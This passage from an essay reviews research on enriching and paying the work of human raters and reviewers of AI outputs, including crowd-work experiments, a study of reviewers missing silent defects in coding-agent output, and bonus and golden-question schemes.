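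Newer syntheses don't fill this gap. *Placing job characteristics in context*, which combines surveys since 1975, found that workers now report more skill variety and autonomy on average. A rater with a fixed scale and time limit may therefore be comparing her job with more varied ones, but the analysis concerns job characteristics and satisfaction. Parker (2014), in *Beyond motivation*, cites a review that counted work design theory among the few organisational theories that are important, valid and useful, and thinks researchers have given the subject too little attention.

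### Adding tasks and adding knowledge

The conventional job closest to rating work is probably clerical processing. Campion and McClelland (1991), in *Interdisciplinary Examination of the Costs and Benefits of Enlarged Jobs*, studied a financial services company where coders assigned codes to files and keyers then typed the information into a computer. The company created a third job, processor, that combined both tasks. The researchers compared 56 processors with 46 coders and 49 keyers, and asked managers about each job.

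Processors were more satisfied and less bored. People also thought processors gave better customer service and had a better chance of catching errors. But the combined job needed more training, and managers rated it higher on the factors that usually determine pay. Contrary to expectations, processors reported no more mental overload than coders and keyers, no greater chance of making errors and no loss of efficiency.

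This result doesn't fit Herzberg's zeros well, because the company mostly joined two routine tasks. One explanation is that the tasks were consecutive. A processor followed a file through two stages, so her job had more task identity as well as more variety, and she could come across her own coding mistakes when she typed the file. A rater who checks an answer's sources and then grades the answer has a similar job. A rater who grades answers and also transcribes recordings learns nothing about her grading from the transcription.

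The finding about catching errors matters most here, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on people's answers to a single question, not on a count of errors, and workers' and managers' answers had a correlation of only 0.17 across the 11 jobs in the study. Even if the processors did flag more mistakes, the answers don't show whether they were better at spotting mistakes or more willing to flag them.

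A second study, in 1993, followed the same kind of work for two years and distinguished two ways of making a job bigger, which Nextgov's *Building better jobs for feds* (2012) describes. Some employees combined coding and keying, as before. Others still only coded, but learned to do it for more products, each with its own information and cost structures. By the end, adding tasks had mostly brought drawbacks, while adding knowledge had mostly brought benefits.

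This is a reason for a manager to teach a rater who judges answers about tax to judge answers about contracts too, rather than give her a formatting checklist. But she has to be able to learn the new subject, because a rater who doesn't know enough about contracts will make worse judgments even if she enjoys the variety.

The reversal is also a reason not to judge a redesign by its first few months. Herzberg's correspondents performed worse before they improved, while the company's combined jobs looked good at first. Campion, Mumford and colleagues (2005) list the difference between short-term and long-term effects among eight obstacles to redesigning work, along with enlargement without enrichment.

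### Knowing who benefits

Task significance is the characteristic with the best experimental evidence, and changing it can take little effort. Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) arranged for callers at a fundraising organisation to talk briefly with someone who had benefited from the money. A month later, those callers were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money. Callers who had no contact with the beneficiary did not improve, and neither did those who read and discussed a letter from the same person.

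Most of that gain came from working longer. The callers raised 2.71 times as much money but spent 2.42 times as long on the phone, so they raised only about 12% more per minute. The extra time is valuable in fundraising, where persistence brings in donations. But a rater who spends more than twice as long on the queue doesn't necessarily read the outputs any better, and after several hours she may read them worse.

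A laboratory experiment by the same researchers used editing, a task closer to reviewing. People who had respectful contact with the person their editing would help kept working longer, because they felt their work had more impact. Spending more time on a text gives an editor more chance to find mistakes, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

*The significance of task significance* (2008) reports three more field experiments by Grant. Fundraising callers who learned about the significance of their work again did better than two comparison groups and better than they had before. Lifeguards became more dedicated and more helpful, apparently because they felt their work made a difference and people valued it. In the third experiment, the effect on new callers depended on how conscientious they were and how much they cared about helping others.

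Of the jobs in this research, only lifeguarding consists largely of watching for rare emergencies. But the experiment measured the lifeguards' dedication and helping, not how quickly they noticed a swimmer in trouble. Dedication might make a lifeguard scan the pool more carefully, or it might equally show up in extra shifts and better-kept equipment.

These results suggest that raters should hear from people who use the AI system, preferably in person, since the letter did not work for the callers. This is easier to arrange for a hospital's reviewers than for contractors on a platform. Dias found that job posts for data work often leave out the client's name, and raters who don't know what the product is would struggle to meet its users.

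### Moving people between tasks

Herzberg argued against job rotation, but his experiment didn't test it. The company considered moving the correspondents between units with different customers, but he rejected this as one of several ways to enlarge the job without enriching it.

Hackman and Oldham leave open whether rotating between tasks helps. They describe research showing that people become less alert as they get used to a task and regain alertness when they return to it after a rest. Rotation could therefore help if managers found the right times to switch. But if alertness declines over a shift however tasks and rest alternate, rotation would be of limited use in the long run. Laboratory results on changing tasks are also mixed, so managers have little reason to expect much from rotation.

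The content of the new task probably matters more than the switch. Moving a rater between queues of pairs with the same rules gives her some variety. If each queue covers a different subject and she has to learn its rules, rotation also adds knowledge, and the two-year study of coders becomes relevant. But Herzberg also recommended letting people become experts in a specialised task, and a rater who moves every week may never become one. Wong and Campion add that combining similar tasks tends to make a job less motivating than combining different ones.

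### Objections and replies

In much of this research, the same person describes her job and says how she feels about it. A rater may give her job high marks for autonomy simply because she is in a good mood. Hackman and Oldham acknowledge that this could have inflated their correlations between job descriptions and satisfaction. But employees' descriptions had a typical correlation of 0.65 with those of researchers who had watched the work for an hour or two. When Campion and McClelland compared one group's description of a job with another group's report of its effects, the average correlation fell only from 0.53 to 0.50.

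The objection still has some force against the combined clerical job, because trained analysts who observed the work found no reliable difference between the processor's job and the separate ones. But there were only eight analysts, and the researchers calculated that the comparison had about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the result isn't strong evidence that the processors imagined the difference.

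Selection is a more serious problem. Companies may give richer jobs to better workers, and better workers may look for such jobs. The processors weren't a random sample of clerks. Adjusting for age, experience and past appraisals hardly changed the results, but adjusting for pay made most differences only marginally significant. A bigger job can itself justify higher pay, though, so adjusting for pay may remove part of the job's effect. Selection is less of a concern in Grant's comparisons of callers, because the researchers changed the callers' contact with a beneficiary and then measured their work.

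Responsibility and variety are also hard to separate in ordinary jobs. *Why Are Jobs Designed the Way They Are?* (2005) found that jobs with many tasks also tend to allow more discretion and require more skill. So if a survey finds that workers in these jobs are happier, it can't show whether they like the extra tasks or the extra discretion. A company can find out only by changing the two separately, as the clerical study did with tasks and knowledge.

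Attempts to make jobs more motivating are also "often unsuccessful", according to Wong and Campion. Campion and McClelland, however, reviewed more than 20 earlier field studies and concluded that most such attempts had worked. Campion worked on both papers, and they cite some of the same failures, so they differ mainly in emphasis. Campion and McClelland also note that researchers in the earlier studies mostly looked for benefits such as satisfaction and paid little attention to drawbacks.

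Those costs can decide the matter for short contracts. If a richer job takes 40 extra hours of training and the rater then works 1,000 hours, training adds 4% to the paid time. If the project ends after 200 hours, it adds 20%. A rater who also writes prompts and discusses unclear cases does fewer comparisons. This is worthwhile only if the remaining labels improve enough to make up for the lost comparisons, or if the prompts and discussions are useful in themselves.

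Some people like simple work. A student who rates answers for two hours in the evening may want clear instructions, fair pay and no meetings. In the clerical study, preferences changed the relationship between a job's design and its effects in only 8 of 48 analyses, and then only slightly. But those clerks had regular jobs and, on average, said they preferred challenging work. Hackman and Oldham advise a slow and careful approach with people whose growth needs are weak, and Herzberg wrote that not all jobs can be enriched and not all need to be. If the richer role is optional, people who prefer the simple one can keep it.

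### Attention

Most of these studies measured satisfaction, motivation or persistence. None measured hits and false alarms over time, so they can't show that enrichment prevents a vigilance decrement. The processors' lower boredom is somewhat more relevant, since the underload account predicts that people should attend better to work they find less monotonous. But a person can be less bored over a whole day and still miss an error after an hour of unbroken reading.

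Enrichment might also make it harder to pay attention. A reviewer responsible for a subject area has to answer messages and advise colleagues, and each interruption could make her lose her place in a long answer. Scheduling those duties between blocks of review would prevent some of these interruptions and give her breaks from reading.

A manager choosing between these options should probably start with feedback. Of the five characteristics, it had the highest correlation with rated performance, though the correlation was small, and improving it does not require reassigning work. Adding a related subject is a reasonable next step for raters who will stay long enough to learn it. Adding unrelated small tasks has the least support, since the early benefits of extra tasks in the clerical study did not last.

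## Enriching annotation and review work

Herzberg's correspondents and the clerks at the financial company had regular jobs, but many raters are closer to crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online for people they never meet. Researchers have tried several kinds of enrichment with crowd workers. Most got people to do more work, but gains in accuracy were much rarer.

### Explaining the purpose

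The easiest change is to tell people what their labels are for. This takes a few minutes at the start of a project and leaves the rest of the working day the same.

Chandler and Kapelner ran the best test in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012). They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, to mark cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate fell in steps to 2 cents.

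One group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, who thanked them for it. A second group was told to mark "objects of interest" and got no explanation. A third group got the same instructions as the second, but was also told that their work would be discarded.

| | Purpose explained | No explanation | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation: finished at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
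| Quantity: finished five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Quality: cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Explaining the purpose of the work raised participation and the number of images labelled. For every 1,000 people who started, the group told the purpose labelled about 5,700 images, compared with about 4,700 in the group that wasn't told.

The effect on quality is doubtful. The table averages each worker's score, which gives a gain of 2.5 points. When every image counts equally, the gain is only 0.7 points and could easily be due to chance. People who labelled more than ten images were about 14 points less accurate than those who labelled only a few, so some of the extra work was probably careless.

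Discarding the work lowered quality by about 7 points but hardly changed quantity. The task may have felt pointless, or people may have stopped aiming carefully because they knew nobody would check. The second explanation seems more likely, since in a survey afterwards the third group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the second group did. A manager should make sure raters know that somebody uses their labels, but shouldn't expect an inspiring introduction to make the labels more accurate.

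### Giving people a whole case

A rater assigned a whole case follows one conversation from start to finish, instead of judging single answers from twenty. She learns the context only once and can notice when a later answer contradicts an earlier one.

*Curiosity Killed the Cat, but Makes Crowdwork Better* (Law, Yin and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people keep working because they want to see the whole of what they are working on. The researchers cut a recording of an article about the tennis player Roger Federer into 30 clips and asked people to transcribe them out of order. The first three clips paid a total of 45 cents and each further clip paid one cent, so few people would have continued for the money.

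Among people who only transcribed, 31% finished all 30 clips. Other groups were also asked who the article was about and could enter a guess. When each finished clip revealed another sentence of the article, 47% finished, as did 47% of those who uncovered pieces of a scrambled photograph. The question alone did not raise the completion rate (29%), so people apparently needed to see progress toward the answer.

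These gains are less certain than they look. Neither 47% figure was reliably different from 31% in a direct comparison. The difference became clear only when the researchers adjusted for the enjoyment, effort and sense of competence that people reported after the task. The typical error rate was 4.3% without the puzzle and about 3.5% in the two best versions, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found little sign of a benefit for two articles that people already considered interesting, so a cardiologist reading unusual cases may not need a puzzle.

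Breaking work into smaller pieces can improve it. *Break it down* (2015) compared large tasks with sets of small ones in arithmetic, sorting and transcription. The small tasks took longer overall but gave better results and a better experience. Results in programming are more mixed. In a comparison by Aghayi and LaToza, cited in *Task performance and platform commitment* (Scheel, Mendling and Schlagwein, 2025), very small tasks made each developer less productive, but the project moved faster and the code was about as good.

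Medical advice often can't be split cleanly into steps the way a long sum can, because whether a dose is safe depends on the patient's history. A manager could give one rater the whole case and divide the checking into steps, such as history, doses and advice. This would keep the benefit of small steps while letting the rater see the context, although none of these studies tried it.

### Order, pace and diversions

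A rater who sets her own order and pace might do difficult cases in the morning, group similar ones together and spend ten minutes on an answer that needs it. The closest test of this covered only the order of cases, which the researchers chose.

Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024), in *Paintings, Not Noise*, had 176 crowd workers label images in one of three sequences: grouped by label, grouped by image, or random. A random sequence is mathematically the most varied, but workers perceived the most variety when the sequence was grouped by label. The researchers compare this to coloured dots, which can form a painting when arranged but look like noise when scattered at random.

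Shuffling the queue may therefore do little to relieve monotony. Blocks with a recognisable theme might do more, because people can notice when one ends and the next begins. However, a block of almost entirely sound answers could bring on the prevalence effect.

Short diversions put something enjoyable between tasks without changing the tasks themselves. Law and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Dai and colleagues in which people doing more than an hour of tasks had occasional breaks for an unrelated activity. One activity, a comic that appeared a page at a time, increased the amount of work people did. The tasks included judging the quality of Wikipedia articles, which is fairly close to rating AI outputs, according to a reader's notes on Dai, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*. But Law and colleagues mention no benefit other than increased output. The comic may have kept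 people working partly because they wanted the next page. If so, a plain break of the same length would do less.

### Returning results and questioning the instructions

Returning results might mean giving raters half an hour each Friday to see which of their judgments experts overturned and why. *How well did I do?* tested the appeal of feedback with 145 people on a German crowdwork platform. They read descriptions of hypothetical tasks, and those whose description offered feedback felt more committed to the person setting the task. This is weak evidence for a manager, because participants only reacted to an offer and did no work to score.

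Letting raters question the instructions changes their work more. When a rule doesn't fit an answer, a rater reports it, someone decides how to change it, and the new rule applies to everyone. Direct tests of this are hard to find. Scheel and colleagues cite research by Lukyanenko and colleagues in which people performed better when they could define the data categories themselves. That is much more freedom than questioning a rule, but in both cases workers can use what they notice in the material.

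Both changes take time, and many raters earn money only for finished items. *What do crowd workers think about creative work?* (2020) found that professional crowd workers largely avoid creative tasks because they can't predict how long the work will take, some have had subjective work rejected unfairly, and waiting for other people costs them earnings. The mathematics student whom circe describes likewise earned nothing for an hour's work on one problem. A rater may do best to guess unless she is paid for asking about a rule or can move on to other items while she waits for an answer.

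### Nine characteristics of microtask work

Scheel and colleagues' own study covers more aspects of the job than any of these experiments. They surveyed 558 people on a German platform for microtasks, which take seconds or minutes. The questions covered five characteristics close to those in the job characteristics model and four more about the knowledge the work requires. The platform then supplied the number of tasks each person submitted over about a month and the share that clients approved.

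The researchers also measured two kinds of motivation. People with high autonomous motivation enjoy the work or consider it important. People with high amotivation feel that it isn't worth any effort. The table shows how each characteristic correlated with these and with the approval rate:

| Characteristic | Autonomous motivation | Amotivation | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.25 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
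| Task variety | 0.41 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Task significance | 0.38 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Task identity | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Feedback | 0.22 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Information processing | 0.35 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Problem solving | 0.36 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Skill variety | 0.39 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Specialisation | 0.27 | 0.22 | −0.15 |

All nine characteristics were associated with higher autonomous motivation, as the researchers expected. But autonomous motivation had almost no correlation with approval (0.02) or with the number of tasks (0.03). Amotivation had a somewhat stronger correlation with approval (−0.17), which corresponds to about 3% of the variation.

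Most surprisingly, none of the nine characteristics went with a higher approval rate (last column). People who rated their work one point higher on a five-point scale for information processing, skill variety or specialisation had approval rates about 3 percentage points lower. Scheel and colleagues suggest that knowledge demands may be harmful in such low-skilled work. But demanding tasks are also easier to get wrong, and clients may be quicker to reject work that involves judgment, so people who choose such tasks could have lower approval rates however carefully they work.

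Specialisation was also associated with more amotivation, although the researchers had predicted less. They think that narrowing an already tiny task makes it feel less meaningful. The wording of the questionnaire may have contributed. The scale is meant to measure depth of knowledge, but one statement describes the job as "highly specialized in terms of purpose, tasks, or activities", so somebody who draws boxes round cars all day could reasonably agree with it.

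Scheel and colleagues advise clients to concentrate on preventing amotivation instead of trying to raise autonomous motivation. They point to task identity and task variety, which were associated with less amotivation. Going by their own figures, this would help very little. A one-point rise in task identity was associated with 0.17 points less amotivation, and each point of amotivation with an approval rate 3 percentage points lower, which implies a gain of half a percentage point. The remaining, direct relationship between task identity and approval was negative, at about 2 points, which more than cancels that gain.

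The researchers didn't change anyone's job, so the study can't show that richer tasks would lower quality. They also deliberately invited people with unusually high or low records, and each person described the platform's work in general rather than a particular task. Still, a manager can't cite this study as evidence that more variety or autonomy would make raters more accurate.

### Whole plans and single permission requests

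Reviewers of AI agents can also get larger or smaller units of work. Claude Code asks users for permission to run single commands, and sometimes also asks them to approve a whole plan before it starts. Users reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

That is plausible because a plan describes a complete piece of work, which an engineer can compare with what she wanted. A request to run one command gives her much less to think about.

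But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose users object to 3% of the separate decisions in a plan, just as they object to 3% of commands. If a plan contains 16 such decisions, the chance that they object to at least one is:

1 − 0.97^16 = 39%

In this invented case, users reject 39% of plans without paying any more attention to each decision. A user may also reject a sound plan because it reminds her of something she forgot to ask for. Testing whether the larger unit makes people more attentive would require putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission request for others. The study with 1,053 testers used only permission requests.

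A reviewer who approves an agent's plan still needs to check the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. An agent can depart from a good plan, and a reviewer who remembers approving the plan may be less inclined to check.

### When people check an agent's code closely

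*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that gave reviewers a complete piece of work and recorded how they checked it. Thirty-six people were asked to produce six short Python functions with a coding agent. They had the full requirements, worked at their own pace and could read, edit and test the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

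People failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They already had much of what enrichment offers, including a whole task and freedom over how to do it, so those conditions are not enough to ensure that people fix such defects.

Most people made an effort. In 65 of the 71 cases they checked more than the task required, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check itself. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but revealed nothing, whereas testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

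After three tasks, the researchers showed people how their solutions had done. The second round went better:

| Silent defects where people | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| did any extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing the effect of returning results to reviewers. After seeing their results, people checked about as often as before, but they chose better checks and better understood what those checks showed. No comparison group did the second round without seeing its results, so practice could explain the improvement. One participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Such suspicion helps in an experiment with planted errors but may fade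 after a month of ordinary work.

Suspicion may fade much sooner. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers are most alert for the next item or so after catching an agent's mistake, and a manager can't rely on one bad incident to keep them careful for the rest of the day.

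People spent almost eleven minutes on the defects they fixed and about six on those they missed. Fixing a defect takes time, so these figures don't justify a minimum reviewing time. Skill also seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could show which requirements the checks don't test. They haven't tried this yet, but a manager can easily do something similar by asking each reviewer to name one untested requirement and test it before approving.

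### Rotation, shifts and unaided practice

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a longer list of changes to reviewing work. They argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. Their paper takes a position and contains no experiments. It draws most of the proposals from earlier research on automation, but it describes no trial of these schedules with people who review agents' work. The closest evidence for each varies a good deal:

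| Proposal | Change to the working day | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | The reviewer stops after a set time | Tested in laboratory vigilance tasks, usually with good results |
| Rotation | She changes tasks, or alternates between working with and without AI | Mixed laboratory results on changing tasks; alternating with and without AI is untested here |
| Shifts | Several people share a long or high-stakes task | Untested here |
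| Unaided practice | She regularly does the underlying work herself | Untested here; more skilled programmers fixed more silent defects |
| Batch review | She sees a finished group of related changes together | Indirect: users reject more plans than single requests |
| Role separation | Nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving | Untested here |

A reviewer who no longer writes code will eventually struggle to judge it, so it makes sense for her to practice writing it unaided. One afternoon a week takes a tenth of her working time, and it is unknown whether that is too little to preserve her skill or more than she needs. A team could start with the people who have stopped doing the work themselves, since their skills are most at risk.

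When a shift changes partway through an agent's task, the person taking over has not seen the earlier decisions and has to reconstruct them from notes. That partly undoes the benefit of giving one person a whole case, so it makes sense to hand over between tasks wherever possible.

### Where enrichment can do harm

More discretion can make raters less consistent with each other. If one rater flags 20 of 100 answers as harmful and another flags 30 of the same 100, they must disagree on at least 10, however carefully they read. Their different standards then appear in the training data as if they were differences between the answers. A manager can limit this by letting raters choose how they check an answer while everyone applies the same definition of harm. Raters can still challenge the definition, as long as any change applies to the whole team from the same date.

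Telling raters about a project's aims can also bias them. A rater who learns that the client wants shorter answers may start to prefer short answers that leave out something important. If she knows which answer comes from the new model, she may favour it because she expects it to be better. Because the whole team hears the same explanation, they would share the bias, and collecting more labels wouldn't remove it. It is safer to tell raters who will use the system and how a mistake could harm those people, without revealing which answer the client hopes will win.

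None of these experiments measured either risk, and the tumour-cell study could easily have missed this kind of bias. Its quality score was the share of real cells that people marked, so the score would not have fallen if workers who knew they were looking for cancer had also marked more things that weren't cells.

Ownership also creates a conflict for reviewers. An engineer who looks after a feature from plan to finished code has a rich job and knows the work well enough to spot subtle errors, but she also wants the feature to ship. Mitchell and colleagues' rule about role separation would take final approval away from her. For routine changes, her knowledge is probably worth more than an outsider's independence. If a change could do serious damage, she could do the detailed review and someone with no stake in the deadline could decide whether it goes ahead.

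## Choosing how to pay raters

Making the work richer rarely made crowd workers more accurate. Higher pay usually gets people to do more work, but it improves their judgment mainly when extra effort can improve the answer and the manager can tell whether they made that effort.

### What each payment scheme rewards

| Scheme | What it rewards | How a rater can gain by judging worse |
|---|---|---|
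| Hourly pay | Time logged | Skim, and spend the rest of the time on something else |
| Pay per item | Items finished | Skim every item and finish more of them |
| Bonus for accuracy | Right answers on the items the buyer checks | Take care only with items that look like checks |
| Bonus for agreement | Matching other raters | Choose what most people would probably choose |

Paying per item creates the sharpest conflict between earning more and rating carefully. If each comparison pays $2, a rater who takes six minutes to read and check both answers earns $20 an hour, while one who skims them in two minutes earns $60. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but a careless rater still earns as much as a careful one, with less effort.

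Contracts can combine hourly and per-task pay. The hourly rate advertised to circe's friend, for example, covered only problems that were hard enough for the model. Time limits have a similar effect. At $30 an hour with a 20-minute limit, a task pays at most $10, so a rater who needs 40 minutes to check an answer's sources earns $15 an hour. A manager who buys labels through a vendor should ask about both the hourly rate and what happens to pay when a task runs over the limit.

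A bonus for agreeing with other raters is attractive because the buyer doesn't need to know the right answers, but it can reward raters for misreporting their judgments. Suppose a rater thinks the shorter of two answers is better and expects 70% of her colleagues to choose the longer one. If matching a randomly chosen colleague pays 10 cents, she expects to earn 3 cents on average for her honest choice and 7 for the longer answer. Raters can all earn more by following the same shortcut, and a shared shortcut can mislead a reward model in a way that random mistakes don't. Agreement bonuses are safer when an item has a clear right answer, because a careful rater can expect other careful raters to find it too.

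### Paying for care that the buyer can't see

A buyer can't see how carefully a rater read two answers, and usually checks only a sample of the rater's labels. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The buyer (the principal) sets the terms, and the rater (the agent) then decides how hard to work, knowing how the buyer will check.

Take an invented rater for whom careful work costs $4 an hour more in effort than skimming. The buyer checks a few of her labels every hour and pays a bonus if they pass. She passes 90% of the time if she is careful and 55% if she skims, so an hour is worth:

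careful: base pay + 0.90 × bonus − $4

careless: base pay + 0.55 × bonus

Being careful pays only if 0.35 × bonus is more than $4, so the bonus must exceed 4 ÷ 0.35 = $11.43 an hour.

A check that separates careful from careless work better allows a smaller bonus. Suppose the rater gets 95% of test items right when she is careful and 75% when she skims. The number of items then makes a large difference:

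| Test items | Needed to pass | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 56% | $11.76 |
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 24% | $5.97 |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 9% | $4.80 |

However good the check is, the bonus can't fall below $4, because the rater would then save more by skimming than she could lose.

A smaller bonus doesn't necessarily lower the wage bill. Suppose a careful rater would turn down the job unless it paid $24 an hour on average. With two test items, the buyer could offer about $13.40 in base pay and an $11.76 bonus. With 20 items, the buyer could offer about $19.56 in base pay and a $4.80 bonus. Both offers cost the buyer $24 an hour on average, but a careful rater who fails the check by bad luck loses much more under the first.

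The value of better checks therefore depends on how raters feel about risk. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that if raters care only about their average pay, a buyer can get the ideal level of care even with a weak check, by making more of their pay depend on the result. If raters dislike uncertain pay, they want compensation for the risk, and a better check saves the buyer money. The second case is more realistic because many raters depend on this income.

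### Expert checks and repeated items

Good checks are hard to design for preference work because careful people can disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares two kinds of check. In an expert check, an expert labels some of the same items as the rater, and the buyer counts how often the two agree. In a self-consistency check, the rater sees some items twice, and the buyer counts how often she makes the same choice.

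Suppose 75% of careful people, experts included, prefer one of two answers. A careful rater then agrees with the expert only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while someone who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. The same careful rater might repeat her own choice 95% of the time. If the buyer pays a bonus in proportion to the share of matches, and being careful again costs $4 an hour, the two checks need very different stakes:

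| Check | Careful rater matches | Coin-flipper matches | Bonus for a perfect score must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62.5% | 50% | 4 ÷ 0.125 = $32 |
| Self-consistency | 95% | 50% | 4 ÷ 0.45 = $8.89 |

Expert checks can also take a lot of time. The paper uses four existing preference datasets to estimate how many items a buyer would need to tell a fully attentive rater from a less attentive one. Even under ideal conditions, three of the datasets required about 100 to 500 items. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to redo a few hundred of them, and the company might as well have the experts do the rating. The fourth dataset contained clearer preferences and required far fewer items.

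The case for self-consistency checks assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match her earlier choice every time and earn the full bonus. A rater who remembers the item will too, unless the buyer leaves enough time between the two showings. The check can also penalise attentive raters who have no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues thought such raters were common among those who contradicted themselves.

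The comparison rests on theory and simulations, not on tests of either check with real raters. The paper's main payment simulations assume that a fully attentive rater contradicts herself on only 1% of repeated items, though the general pattern held for other values. Repeating items is still a cheap way to catch random clicking, but to catch raters who choose by length, a buyer would also need items whose better answer is clearly the shorter one.

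### Pass marks and graded bonuses

So far the rater has had only two choices, but real raters can be more or less careful. *How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) both analyse a rater who can choose any level of care. If the bonus depends on a pass mark, she has a reason to aim just above it.

Suppose the buyer uses 200 test items, sets the pass mark at 180 and pays raters who pass a bonus of $6 an hour. Each extra percentage point of accuracy takes effort that the rater values at 20 cents an hour. At 95% accuracy she passes 99.9% of the time, and at 93.5% she still passes about 98% of the time. Dropping to 93.5% saves her 30 cents' worth of effort an hour and costs her about 12 cents an hour in lost bonuses, so she does better by easing off.

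Adding test items therefore helps less than one would expect from ordinary statistics. The papers measure how far the buyer's result falls short of the result under an ideal contract, in which the buyer can see the rater's care directly. With a pass mark, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. With a graded bonus, which pays according to the share of items that pass, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 to 400 checked items leaves about 44% of the original shortfall under a pass mark and 25% under a graded bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no other contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

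In the invented example, a graded bonus would pay slightly more than 20 cents an hour for each percentage point of test items the rater got right. She could no longer gain by easing off, and one unlucky mistake would cost her only part of the bonus. She would always have something left to lose, and Esterman and colleagues found that a constant stake slowed the decline in attention once people knew the task.

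One argument for pass marks, from Liu and colleagues, is that they let the buyer control more precisely how careful the rater will be. A graded bonus can't guarantee a particular level of care, because the result depends on how burdensome each rater finds the effort. If a project needs every rater to meet a minimum standard, a pass mark may be worth using despite its disadvantages.

### Two requirements for golden questions

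Golden questions avoid some problems with expert checks because the buyer chooses items whose answers are almost certain. Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for these questions. The answers must be certain, since otherwise careful raters may fail. The questions must also match the rest in format and kind of material, or raters can recognize them and work carefully only on those.

They find suitable questions by scoring each pair with an existing reward model and selecting the pairs where it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then review the selection. They also recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

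But selecting questions by the reward model's confidence favours easy ones, which even a rater who skims may get right. The model may also be most confident about pairs in which the better answer is much longer, so a rater who just picks the longer answer would pass. A buyer can reduce both problems by adding some questions with subtle errors that experts have confirmed, though these take more work to prepare.

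Liu and colleagues tested how well golden questions identify good raters, with 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers nine times, and two of the nine questions were checks. Half of the people got ordinary golden questions as checks. The other half got the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right. The table shows their accuracy on the other seven questions:

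| Type of check | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated the two groups somewhat better, as expected from the second requirement. But the gap between the groups was only 4 points larger than with the other type of check. With seven questions, each answer is worth 14 points of a person's score, so the difference is less than a third of one answer per person. Only 45 people saw each type of check.

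The added instruction may also have confused people. One check required them to select an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, while the general instructions asked for the safer answer. A careful person who followed the general instructions would have failed that check, which could make the gap in the second row smaller.

The experiment supports using golden questions to identify careful raters. It doesn't show that a bonus makes raters more careful, because both groups could earn the same one. To find out whether the bonus helps, a buyer would have to compare raters who can earn it with raters who can't.

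### Letting raters skip

A rater who doesn't know the answer has to guess if the software requires a label. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou designed a payment rule that gives her a reason to skip the question. The buyer hides questions with known answers among the other items and starts her bonus at a small amount. Each of these hidden questions she gets right multiplies the bonus, each one she skips leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer to any of them reduces it to zero.

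The multiplier depends on how sure the buyer wants the rater to be before she answers. For a threshold of T, each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T. If she has a probability p of being right, answering multiplies her expected bonus by p/T, which raises it only when p is greater than T. When there are two possible answers, a random guess is right half the time, so T has to be above 50%.

With a threshold of 75%, the multiplier is 4/3. Suppose the bonus starts at 50 cents and there are ten golden questions:

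| What the rater does | Average bonus |
|---|---|
| Answers all ten, with a 95% chance of being right each time | $5.32 |
| Skips all ten | $0.50 |
| Guesses all ten | $0.01 |

Under Shah and Zhou's payment rule, guessing earns almost nothing, which makes the rule much better than pay per item. They proved that no other rule meets all their conditions, one of which is that a person who gets every attempted golden question wrong receives no bonus. In their tests with several hundred online workers, error rates fell without higher spending.

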